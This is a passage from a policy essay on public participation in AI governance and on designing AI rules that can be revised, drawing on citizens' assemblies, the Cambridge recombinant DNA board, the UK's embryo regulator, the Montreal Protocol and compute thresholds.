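which is about 29 percent for a panel of 24 and a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. Quotas prevent this, but only for the characteristics that the organiser thought to check. Small panels are therefore better at working out proposals than at measuring support for them, and an organiser can combine the two by letting a panel draft a rule and a large sample vote on it.

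Organisers can also influence a panel less visibly, through their choice of evidence. A developer that picks the experts and writes the briefing can steer even a perfectly representative panel, so panels should be able to hear from critics and call their own witnesses. Control groups also help, by separating the effect of taking part from the effect of the news at the time. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, and the organisers compared the results with those of control groups. This comparison can't show that the briefing was fair, so organisers should also publish the briefing.

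### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues devised six "Democracy Levels", inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars, to describe how much power a public process has. Each level transfers more of a decision away from the company, agency or other body that would otherwise make it alone. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | Role of the public process | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
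|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | Informs | A panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | A panel writes usable rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a method it fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds | The panel's rules take effect, and the company can't veto them unless an agreed process finds them infeasible |
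| L4 | Starts automatically | A set event, such as the planned deployment of a new model, triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Governs itself | Public bodies that check one another decide when and how to hold such processes |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can limit a commitment, for instance by making a panel's rules binding for two years. Moving from L1 to L2 is probably the most useful step for a cautious company, because the company keeps its veto but can no longer invent a reason for using it after seeing the result.

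The levels measure only power, and Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, including whether participants are representative and informed, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether the wider public trusts the process. They warn that giving more power to a weak process can commit everyone to a bad decision. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Its advice on broader policy reaches only L1.

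### Two companies consult the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles. In the method it used in 2023, a grader model compared two possible responses and chose the one that better fitted a principle. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own.

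The organisers made many choices that affected the result. They admitted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because unscreened participants in a pilot had been confused. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that it considered hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or infeasible, which left 275. Polis had sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and the team kept only statements with enough support in both. They merged similar statements and reworded them for training. The consensus rule excluded two opposing statements on whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, although conflicts of that kind are a large part of why people want a democratic process.

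About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The rest put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution and found no significant difference between them in language, mathematics, helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, though Anthropic called the difference small. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* treats this as evidence that public input can make a model better, but one pair of models is weak evidence for that claim.

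The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. Ovadya and colleagues report that one clause went into the training of a deployed model, and they rate the exercise L1. They think it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would process the statements and accept or reject the outcome. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges external reviewers. Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote it without asking the tens of millions of people who use Claude. Anthropic seems to have gone back to L0, at least for this document.

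The closest recent counterpart is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches participants' views, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

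Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. This exercise is also L1, although it changed a document OpenAI was using. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked the final proposals with participants, who had judged each example without weighing wider consequences. For instance, they could approve of erotica without considering children's safety.

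Neither company gave the cost in its announcement. Both exercises took far less of participants' time than the Irish jury did, and neither brought them together to hear witnesses. Meta's forum, held with Stanford and companies including Microsoft and PayPal, did include deliberation. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab said more companies would join a 2026 round.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts, and recombinant DNA

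In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. The laboratory would operate at P3, the second-strictest of four containment levels. Some of Harvard's own biologists thought the work too dangerous for a crowded city. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings and wanted a two-year ban. On 7 July the city council instead agreed to a three-month moratorium on research at P3 and above, and it later extended the moratorium.

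The city manager appointed a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on what should happen next. Its eight voting members, none of whom did recombinant DNA research, included a former mayor with a heating-oil business, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a community activist, a physician and a philosopher of science. They met regularly through the autumn and spent more than 100 hours hearing testimony and deliberating. They also staged a mock trial in which scientists from the two sides questioned each other and the board acted as the jury.

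In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under conditions stricter than the national guidelines, and on 7 February the council made those conditions a city ordinance. The ordinance applied to every laboratory in Cambridge, while the guidelines covered only federally funded work. It banned research at the highest containment level. For P3 work, it required more heavily weakened host organisms than the guidelines did. Laboratories had to train their staff and try to monitor whether experimental organisms survived in workers' bodies. Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the community, and a new city committee would oversee them all.

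Scientists later concluded that most of the research was much safer than people had feared, so some of these conditions probably achieved little. But the conditions did not drive the industry away. Biogen and other companies moved to Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The nearby universities explain much of this growth, but companies also knew which rules they had to meet. A city would have less power over AI, because it can refuse to let a laboratory or data centre open but can't stop its residents from using a model online.

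### The UK's embryo regulator and mitochondrial donation

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) gives lay people a permanent role. Parliament created it in 1990 to license fertility clinics and embryo research. The chair, the deputy chair and at least half of the members must be neither doctors nor scientists involved in the field. Parliament also set limits that the HFEA can't waive, including a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days old.

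Mitochondrial donation tested this arrangement. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Doctors can move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, so that the child has DNA from three people. A daughter could pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children. British law prohibited the procedure, but a 2008 amendment let Parliament permit it later through regulations.

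The HFEA convened an expert panel in 2011 to review safety and effectiveness, and the panel reviewed the evidence three more times by 2016. In 2012 the HFEA consulted the public through deliberative workshops, a representative survey of about 1,000 people, open meetings and an online questionnaire. It told ministers in 2013 that there was broad support for the treatment under strict regulation. Answers to the questionnaire, which anyone could fill in, were noticeably more hostile than those of recruited participants, so a consultation that relied only on volunteers might have reached a different conclusion.

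In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The HFEA still waited for its experts' last review before allowing cautious use in December 2016. It licensed a clinic in Newcastle in March 2017 and required separate approval for each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births among the first 22 women treated, with no sign of mitochondrial disease in the babies.

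The arrangement separated questions of fact from questions of value unusually well. Experts assessed the technique, members of the public said under what conditions they could accept it, and elected politicians decided whether to permit it. The HFEA, a regulator with a lay majority, then handled individual cases. However, ministers appoint the HFEA's members, who therefore represent the public less directly than people chosen by lot would. The process was also slow, taking four and a half years from the start of the consultation to the first licence. In 2016 a New York doctor announced that his team had already used the technique in Mexico, where no rule prohibited it.

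An AI regulator could also have a lay majority and limits set by the legislature. Approving each case separately would work less well for AI, because millions of people use a general-purpose model for different purposes, whereas a fertility treatment has only one. It could work for a few decisions, such as whether to release a new frontier model.

### Decoration, ignorance and delay

Critics often say these exercises are advisory and only for show. All four were formally advisory, since the public participants could not decide anything. The exercises differed in who received the advice and in what the developer, laboratory or clinic could do in the meantime.

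| Process | Did the activity have to wait? | Who made the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution exercise | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's survey | No | OpenAI |
| Cambridge review board | Yes, because of the moratorium | The elected city council |
| UK consultation on mitochondrial donation | Yes, because the law forbade it | Parliament, then the HFEA |

Harvard couldn't ignore the Cambridge board because its laboratory had to wait for the council, but OpenAI could have ignored its survey and kept selling the same product. An advisory panel can therefore have a lot of influence if the activity stays on hold until an elected body has responded to the panel. The Democracy Levels don't account for this, because they classify the panel's formal power and not whether the activity continues by default while the panel works.

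Elected politicians can ignore a panel too. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which brought together 150 people in 2019 and 2020, cost more than 5 million euros and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some, and his government and parliament weakened many others. The members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response. Ireland has sometimes put an assembly's proposals to a referendum, as it did before legalising abortion in 2018, so that voters rather than ministers decide. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Where a referendum would be excessive, a government or company can promise in advance to answer each proposal in writing by a fixed date.

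Lay people lack the expertise for technical diagnosis, but this matters less when they are judging which risks are acceptable. The Cambridge board showed that lay people with enough time can write conditions that laboratories can follow. The board overestimated some dangers, but so had many specialists. A panel on AI that sees only a company's redacted report can't question it properly, however long it meets. It would need to hear from independent assessors who are allowed to say where they disagree with the developer.

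For AI, slowness is the most serious of the three objections. Cambridge took seven months from moratorium to ordinance, long enough for a developer to release several models. Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, proposes starting with a quick consultation of hundreds of millions of people through the chatbots they already use. Within months, this could produce a draft statement of what the public wants from AI and what AI should never do. Participants would then correct the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and a global assembly could later amend or replace it.

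The quick consultation would depend on the companies whose power it is meant to limit, and on their models to summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 frontier models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries of a global survey. Independent researchers would need the raw answers to produce rival summaries. A simpler way to deal with slowness is to let panels set standing rules, such as the level of risk at which a developer must delay a release, and have a regulator apply them to each release.

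In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want a global assembly to help decide how fast frontier AI should advance. They think companies and governments would rather slow down together than race, but don't trust one another to do so. Evaluators hired by the companies, using risk thresholds the companies set, can't reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of companies and governments might set more credible thresholds. It still couldn't check for secret training runs itself, so it would need inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing accepted.

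### Contesting decisions after they are made

Cohen and Suzor argue that consulting the public is not enough, because the company usually chooses the participants, sets the agenda and judges whether the participants' recommendations are feasible. They cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial labs mostly ask for quick input on narrow matters and seldom let the public help define the problem. Even a fair discussion can hide disagreement if everyone feels pressure to agree. A representative group may also overlook a harm that affects only a small minority, and its members can't always speak for people who are absent.

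They want people outside the process to be able to challenge its results, for instance in court or before an ombudsman. The possibility of a challenge gives companies a reason to listen before they decide, and people left out of a panel can still object. In Britain, for example, the campaigner Josephine Quintavalle challenged a decision by the embryo regulator, the HFEA, to allow embryo selection for tissue matching. She took the case to the House of Lords, then the highest court, and lost in 2005, but the HFEA had to defend its legal authority in public.

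A very detailed company policy can be harder to contest. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that Claude's constitution is so comprehensive that it seems to settle questions that should stay open, such as whether AI should identify bombing targets. The essay says legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should answer them. This argument has some merit, although a detailed public document also gives critics more to object to than a vague one.

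The right to object is of little use if people can't find anyone who has to respond. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that gaps in regulation leave some people harmed by AI without redress. The committee also thought developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. If software wrongly flags a worker for discipline, the worker may therefore end up in a dispute with an employer who can't change the software.

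Cohen and Suzor's argument is strongest for harms that people can see and courts can remedy. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, a successful lawsuit a year later comes too late, so the public needs a say before the release. Cambridge used both contestation and deliberation. Dissenting scientists and residents contested Harvard's plan, and their protests led to the moratorium, which gave the review board time to deliberate.

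### Who writes the EU's technical standards

Public participation in making a law can also lose much of its value if specialists later decide what the law means. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have adequate human oversight, accuracy and risk management, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. In 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the EU formally adopts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Companies can comply in other ways, but most will probably follow the standards because doing so is safer.

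Unver argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that relying on technical standards hands political choices to committees dominated by industry and technical experts. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first. A standard might specify how often the system may wrongly send a seriously ill patient to the back of the queue, and whether that rate may be higher for some groups than for others. Engineers can measure the error rate for each group, but their training doesn't equip them to decide what rate is acceptable. Civil-society groups are allowed to help write the standards, but many can't afford to.

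Unver finds similar problems in regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Companies in a sandbox must still respect fundamental rights and core safety rules. But regulators and selected firms usually decide what to test and what counts as success, and the people the system will be used on have little say. Unver also criticises voluntary codes of conduct, which let companies choose their own commitments and often carry no penalty for breaking them.

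Unver's argument rests on democratic theory and other scholars' research. Unver does not count who sits on the committees or trace any particular rule to industry pressure. The EU also pays some outside groups to take part, including ANEC, which represents consumers. However, the national standards bodies hold the votes at CEN and CENELEC, so ANEC can argue against a weak standard but not block it.

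Unver proposes reserving places for public-interest representatives, publishing records of the committees' deliberations, and holding citizens' panels in sandboxes. The places would need funding. The Commission could also put the value judgements to a citizens' panel before it requests a standard. For the hospital system, the panel would decide which errors are tolerable and for whom, and the engineers would then write tests to match.

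## Writing rules that can be revised

Engineers who write an error rate into a hospital standard will base it on the AI systems of that year. Most rules about AI become outdated in this way, usually faster than a legislature can revise them. But if a regulator can change every rule, elected representatives have not settled any of them, and a minister who dislikes a safety duty has to persuade only one official to drop it. The designer therefore has to decide who may change each rule and what should trigger a change.

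### What belongs in the statute

The distinction between facts and values, which helps in choosing questions for a public panel, also helps here. Facts about AI change every few months, while judgements about acceptable risk change more slowly and belong with people whom voters can remove. For frontier models, the division might look like this:

| Part of the rules | Who may change it | What starts a change |
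|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level of catastrophic risk, rights of people affected | Legislature | A fixed date every few years |
| Maximum penalties, power to halt a model | Legislature | A fixed date, or a failed enforcement case |
| Compute threshold at which duties begin | Regulator, within limits in the statute | A yearly measurement |
| Required tests for dangerous capabilities | Regulator, on independent advice | An incident, or a model that outgrows the test |
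| Format of reports | Regulator | Complaints from developers or inspectors |

Each kind of trigger for revising a rule has a weakness. A fixed date is predictable, but it can fall just before important evidence arrives. An accident gets everyone's attention, but only after somebody has been hurt. A measurement, such as a model's score on a test of biological knowledge, can prompt a revision before any harm occurs, but developers can influence the score. Using all three adds little work, because a review that finds nothing new can be short.

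The statute should also set the procedure for changing the rules, including public notice, published evidence, written reasons and access to a court. Since the end of *Chevron* deference, an American statute also has to list the terms that the regulator may redefine.

### Planned adaptation

Since Jimmy Carter in 1978, American presidents have repeatedly ordered agencies to review their old rules, with little effect. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for programmes that did better. They use "planned adaptation" for cases that combine an advance commitment to re-examine a rule from scratch with a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

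The researchers assembled 32 federal initiatives for revising rules, most in health, safety and the environment. They excluded more than half because they couldn't confirm that the agency had carried out the plan or changed anything substantial. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its rules worked, but its staff knew of no study that had led to a revision.

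Five of the 32 programmes qualified. They cover air pollution, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition guidelines for people and for animals. The researchers found their cases partly by asking lawyers and officials for suggestions, so this is not a reliable success rate, but it still suggests that a review clause alone is not enough.

The air pollution programme is the most developed. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research, and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new standard. Congress also paid for extra research on airborne particles, timed to inform the reviews. The original standard covered all suspended particles. When studies linked the worst health effects to the smallest ones, the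 EPA changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres, and later added limits for those under 2.5.

The EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews started only after somebody sued. But it completed reviews for all six pollutants, loosening some standards and tightening others, which suggests that the evidence influenced its decisions.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but can't change aviation rules. Congress made it independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, after the cargo doors of some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The board has since issued more than 10,000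 recommendations, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80 percent of them.

AI has no independent board to investigate serious incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders had to piece together the causes from company statements, a lawsuit and news reports. An independent investigator with access to logs could publish the causes of serious incidents, and the regulator could be required to answer each of the investigator's recommendations in writing by a deadline.

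Regulators and industry are unlikely to ask for rules that can be revised. McCray and colleagues found that outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed the adaptive programmes. Agencies worry that changing their minds makes them look weak, and they have little money for reopening old questions. Companies may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that upsets their plans. Public-interest groups may fear losing to better-funded opponents when a rule is reopened. The objection about stability is fair, because a company has less reason to invest in compliance if the rule may soon disappear. But a permanent rule discourages research, since nobody will pay to study a question that officials regard as closed.

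IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that extended the idea to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. All three change more slowly than frontier AI, for which a five-year cycle is too long. But a testing centre with money for 40 people can't rewrite everything every year. A sensible compromise is to update a few numbers and tests each year and review the whole law about every three years.

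### Six tools and how they fail

Scheduled review is one of six common ways to keep rules current.

| Tool | How it works | Who can block a revision | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The law requires a fresh look by a set date | The agency, by being late, or a legislature that ignores the result | Reports that change nothing |
| Delegated rule-making | The legislature lets a regulator change listed details | The regulator, whoever can overrule it, and courts | Capture, or political pressure |
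| Sunset clause | The rule expires unless the legislature renews it | Anyone who can stop the renewal | A needed protection lapses |
| Regulatory sandbox | Companies test products under supervision, and regulators study the results | The rule-maker, by ignoring the results | Lessons that never reach the rules |
| Outcome duty | The law fixes the result, and companies choose the method | Nobody, for a change of method; the legislature, for the outcome | Nobody can measure the result |
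| Automatic default | A rule in the statute takes effect if the regulator misses a deadline | The regulator, by issuing an empty rule on time | A crude default that the legislature repeals |

Sunset clauses help whoever would prefer not to have the rule. The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons", passed in 1994, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it. For AI, an expiry date is therefore a good way to limit powers that would be dangerous if they became permanent, such as emergency orders or a federal override of state laws. But a duty to test whether models can help people develop biological weapons should not have an expiry date, because a deadlocked legislature would end the duty by doing nothing.

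Duties that specify an outcome should, in theory, stay up to date longest. A law that tells developers to keep the risk of a catastrophe below a stated level needs no amendment when they invent a new way to train models. New Zealand's experience with building rules is discouraging, however. In the early 1990s it replaced detailed construction rules with a code that stated how buildings should perform, such as keeping out water, and let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve them. Builders adopted new cladding and untreated timber, and many houses began to leak and rot. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars to repair.

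A leak eventually becomes visible, but nobody can directly observe whether a model's risk of causing a pandemic is one in a thousand or one in a million. An outcome duty for frontier AI therefore also needs some specific tests, which the regulator can replace as they become outdated.

Sandboxes could help a regulator write those tests, but only if it has to use what it learns. A law could require the regulator to publish the results of each trial and state within a few months whether any rule should change. Otherwise a sandbox can easily end up gathering evidence without changing any rules.

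### The hazardous-waste hammers

By 1984 Congress had lost patience with the EPA's slow progress on hazardous waste. It passed amendments with many deadlines and what EPA (2016) calls "hammer" provisions, requirements that take effect by statute if the agency doesn't issue its own regulations in time.

One hammer applied to businesses that produced between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month. The EPA had until 31 March 1986 to write standards for them, and it published a rule a week before the deadline. The most powerful hammers restricted burying waste in the ground. Congress divided hazardous wastes into groups and set a deadline for each. After that date, nobody could bury untreated waste from the group unless the EPA had issued treatment standards. The deadline for the first group, solvents and dioxins, was 8 November 1986, and the EPA published its rule on 7 November.

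The default works by giving companies a reason to lobby the regulator to hurry. Suppose the regulator's eventual rule would cost an industry $R$ a month and the statutory default would cost it a larger amount, $D$. Without a default, each month of delay saves the industry $R$. With one, each month of delay past the deadline costs the industry $D - R$ more than the rule would.

A stricter default seems to have helped the EPA meet its deadlines. For two middle groups of waste, Congress set a "soft hammer" that still allowed burial under certain conditions if the EPA missed the deadline, and the agency reached those deadlines without standards for many wastes. For the last group, missing the May 1990 deadline would have triggered a complete ban, and the EPA signed the remaining standards that day. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agency also had longer to prepare for the last group.

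Writing the standards quickly caused problems. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down part of the last set because the EPA had let companies dilute some wastes without properly treating them. A regulator that dislikes its task can also avoid the default by issuing an almost empty rule on time, so the statute has to specify the rule's minimum contents.

Congress could use the same method for AI. Suppose it gave a regulator a year to set tests for biological risk, and provided that, by default, nobody could release a model above the compute threshold after that date until two independent assessors had approved it. Developers would then have a strong interest in a properly staffed regulator. But the default has to be one that Congress would let take effect. If companies expect legislators to repeal it at the last minute, they will lobby for the repeal instead.

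### The Montreal Protocol

International rules are harder to revise, because a treaty change normally binds only the countries that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, includes a procedure that avoids this problem.

Countries can change the protocol by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment changes how much of a listed chemical countries may produce or use, and by when. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure in Article 2:

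1. Expert panels assess the evidence, at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus.
4. If that fails, they can vote. An adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
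5. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the formal notice goes out.

Originally, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the biggest users a great deal of power. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, whose text UNEP reproduces, replaced this consumption requirement with the two separate majorities.

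Parties have used adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original treaty, which the EU published as *Montreal Protocol* (1988), would only have halved consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from its 1986 level. By 1992 the parties had agreed that industrialised countries would cut it by 75 percent from 1994 and end it from 1996, with narrow exceptions for essential uses. Two sets of adjustments each took about eight months to take effect. The parties agreed one on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They adopted the other in December 1995, and it took effect mostly in August 1996.

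Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to add hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that the protocol had once encouraged as substitutes. The United States ratified that amendment only in 2022. Countries have accepted fast, binding changes for chemicals they had already agreed to control, but have kept a veto over new commitments. They can also adopt stricter rules of their own, or leave the protocol with a year's notice.

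The ozone layer is healing and should recover around the middle of the century, according to a handbook from the United Nations (2018). The adjustment procedure was only one reason for this. Only a few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes became available, richer countries paid into a fund for poorer ones, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. The parties have always reached consensus, so they have never had to use the vote. The possibility of a vote may have made consensus easier, because a lone objector knew that the others could go ahead.

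An AI treaty could copy the division between adjustments and amendments. Governments would ratify a list of dangerous capabilities and a duty to test for them, and could then jointly adjust the thresholds and test methods. But the two-majority rule would need care. If one group were the countries with frontier developers, and only the United States and China qualified, either could block any change because a majority of that group would require both.

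Getting independent evidence is a bigger difficulty. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air without anyone's permission, and in 2018 they used such measurements to show that somebody was still producing a banned CFC. AI has no equivalent measurement, so parties to an AI treaty would adjust its rules using evidence that developers control.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

The Montreal Protocol became stricter as evidence arrived, whereas American rules for recombinant DNA became looser. The American rules began with scientists' own doubts about the research that later alarmed the city of Cambridge. In 1973 participants at a scientific meeting asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The Academy's panel recommended that researchers postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the conditions for resuming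 them.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that it acknowledged were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment. They formally applied only to NIH-funded work, but other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

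Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, chose guidelines instead of a law for recombinant DNA research. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that guidelines were easier to revise and more acceptable to scientists. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency shouldn't regulate research it also funds. The same conflict of interest led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission.

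Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, traces how the NIH relaxed the rules:

- **December 1978.** A new version eased many requirements and added a procedure for further changes. The NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, the committee discussed it in public, and the director decided. The committee also gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists.
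- **January 1980.** The NIH lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that about 80 percent of all studies used. Many researchers now had to notify only a local safety committee.
- **November 1980.** It lowered containment requirements further and simplified notification again.
- **July 1981.** It exempted most work with K-12 from the guidelines altogether.
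- **April 1982.** Two prominent biologists had proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, and the NIH adopted it.

The evidence for these changes included years of work without an accident and direct tests of the danger. In one set of experiments published in 1979, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. The changes therefore meet both conditions for planned adaptation, and this process is a good model for rules that start strict because nobody yet knows how large a risk is.

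The NIH's approach would be harder to repeat with AI. Scientists who wanted looser rules had a strong incentive to produce evidence for them, but few people gain money or status by proving that a rule is too weak. The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants, which frontier developers don't need. And a year's delay hurts a company in a commercial race far more than it hurt most university biologists. Still, starting with strict rules avoids the worst of the Collingridge dilemma.

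An easily revised guideline can also miss risks outside its original purpose. The NIH's 1976 guidelines forbade releasing modified organisms into the environment. The agency later allowed exceptions, and in 1983 it approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. A federal judge stopped the test the next year because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. The case delayed the research but forced the agency to examine a question its laboratory experts had not studied closely enough.

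### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

The limit of $10^{26}$ operations in California's SB 53 is precise and easy to check, but its meaning changes, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every $h$ months, a model trained at a fixed limit $L$ after $t$ months matches one that would originally have needed

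$$L \cdot 2^{t/h}.$$

If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, then after 18 months a model just under the limit matches one that would originally have needed $3^{1.5} \approx 5.2$ times as much. The best-known measurement is close to that rate. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the requirement halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how this decline affects a limit of $10^{26}$.

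| Halving time | Yearly fall | After 18 months, a model at the limit matches an original | Limit needed after five years to catch the original capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | $4.8 \times 10^{26}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ |

The central estimate therefore gives a factor of about 4.8 after 18 months. The true figure today is probably higher, because the estimate stops in 2023 and leaves out much of the later gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper from Epoch AI, found somewhat faster progress than the earlier work. If the requirement now fell tenfold a year, the factor after 18 months would be about 32.

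Whether the limit should fall or rise over time depends on its purpose. The largest training runs have grown by about four to five times a year, according to Epoch AI. A fixed limit therefore covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier, while missing smaller models that can do what once seemed dangerous. A legislature should lower the limit if it is concerned about a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, and raise it if it wants to regulate only the few most capable developers.

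Under SB 53, a state department must recommend changes to the act's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them, by passing a new law. It could easily ignore this advice while the compute threshold becomes outdated. A statute could instead halve the threshold every eight months unless the regulator published reasons for a different figure, so that delay would no longer weaken the rule.

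A schedule of that kind shouldn't run for long without correction. The two ends of the estimated range differ by a factor of about 3 after one year and about 200 after five. By then the central schedule would also have brought the limit close to the roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and the limit would cover many harmless models. The statute therefore needs a floor, a yearly re-estimate and a second trigger based on tests of what a model can do.

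### How the EU can change the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission can change that threshold itself through a delegated act, a legal instrument for changing specified details of a law. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

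The Commission can use delegated acts to add or remove uses of AI on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and exam marking. New entries have to fall within areas that the Act already names and pose at least as much risk as existing ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act this summer, restates the limits on this power:

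- It lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews itself for equal periods, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects.
- Either of them can revoke the power at any time.
- A delegated act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, which either can extend by another three.

This is a good balance for technical details because the Commission can act in months, but two elected or partly elected bodies can each stop it. The most likely failure is that the Commission leaves an outdated threshold in place, since nothing happens automatically if it doesn't act.

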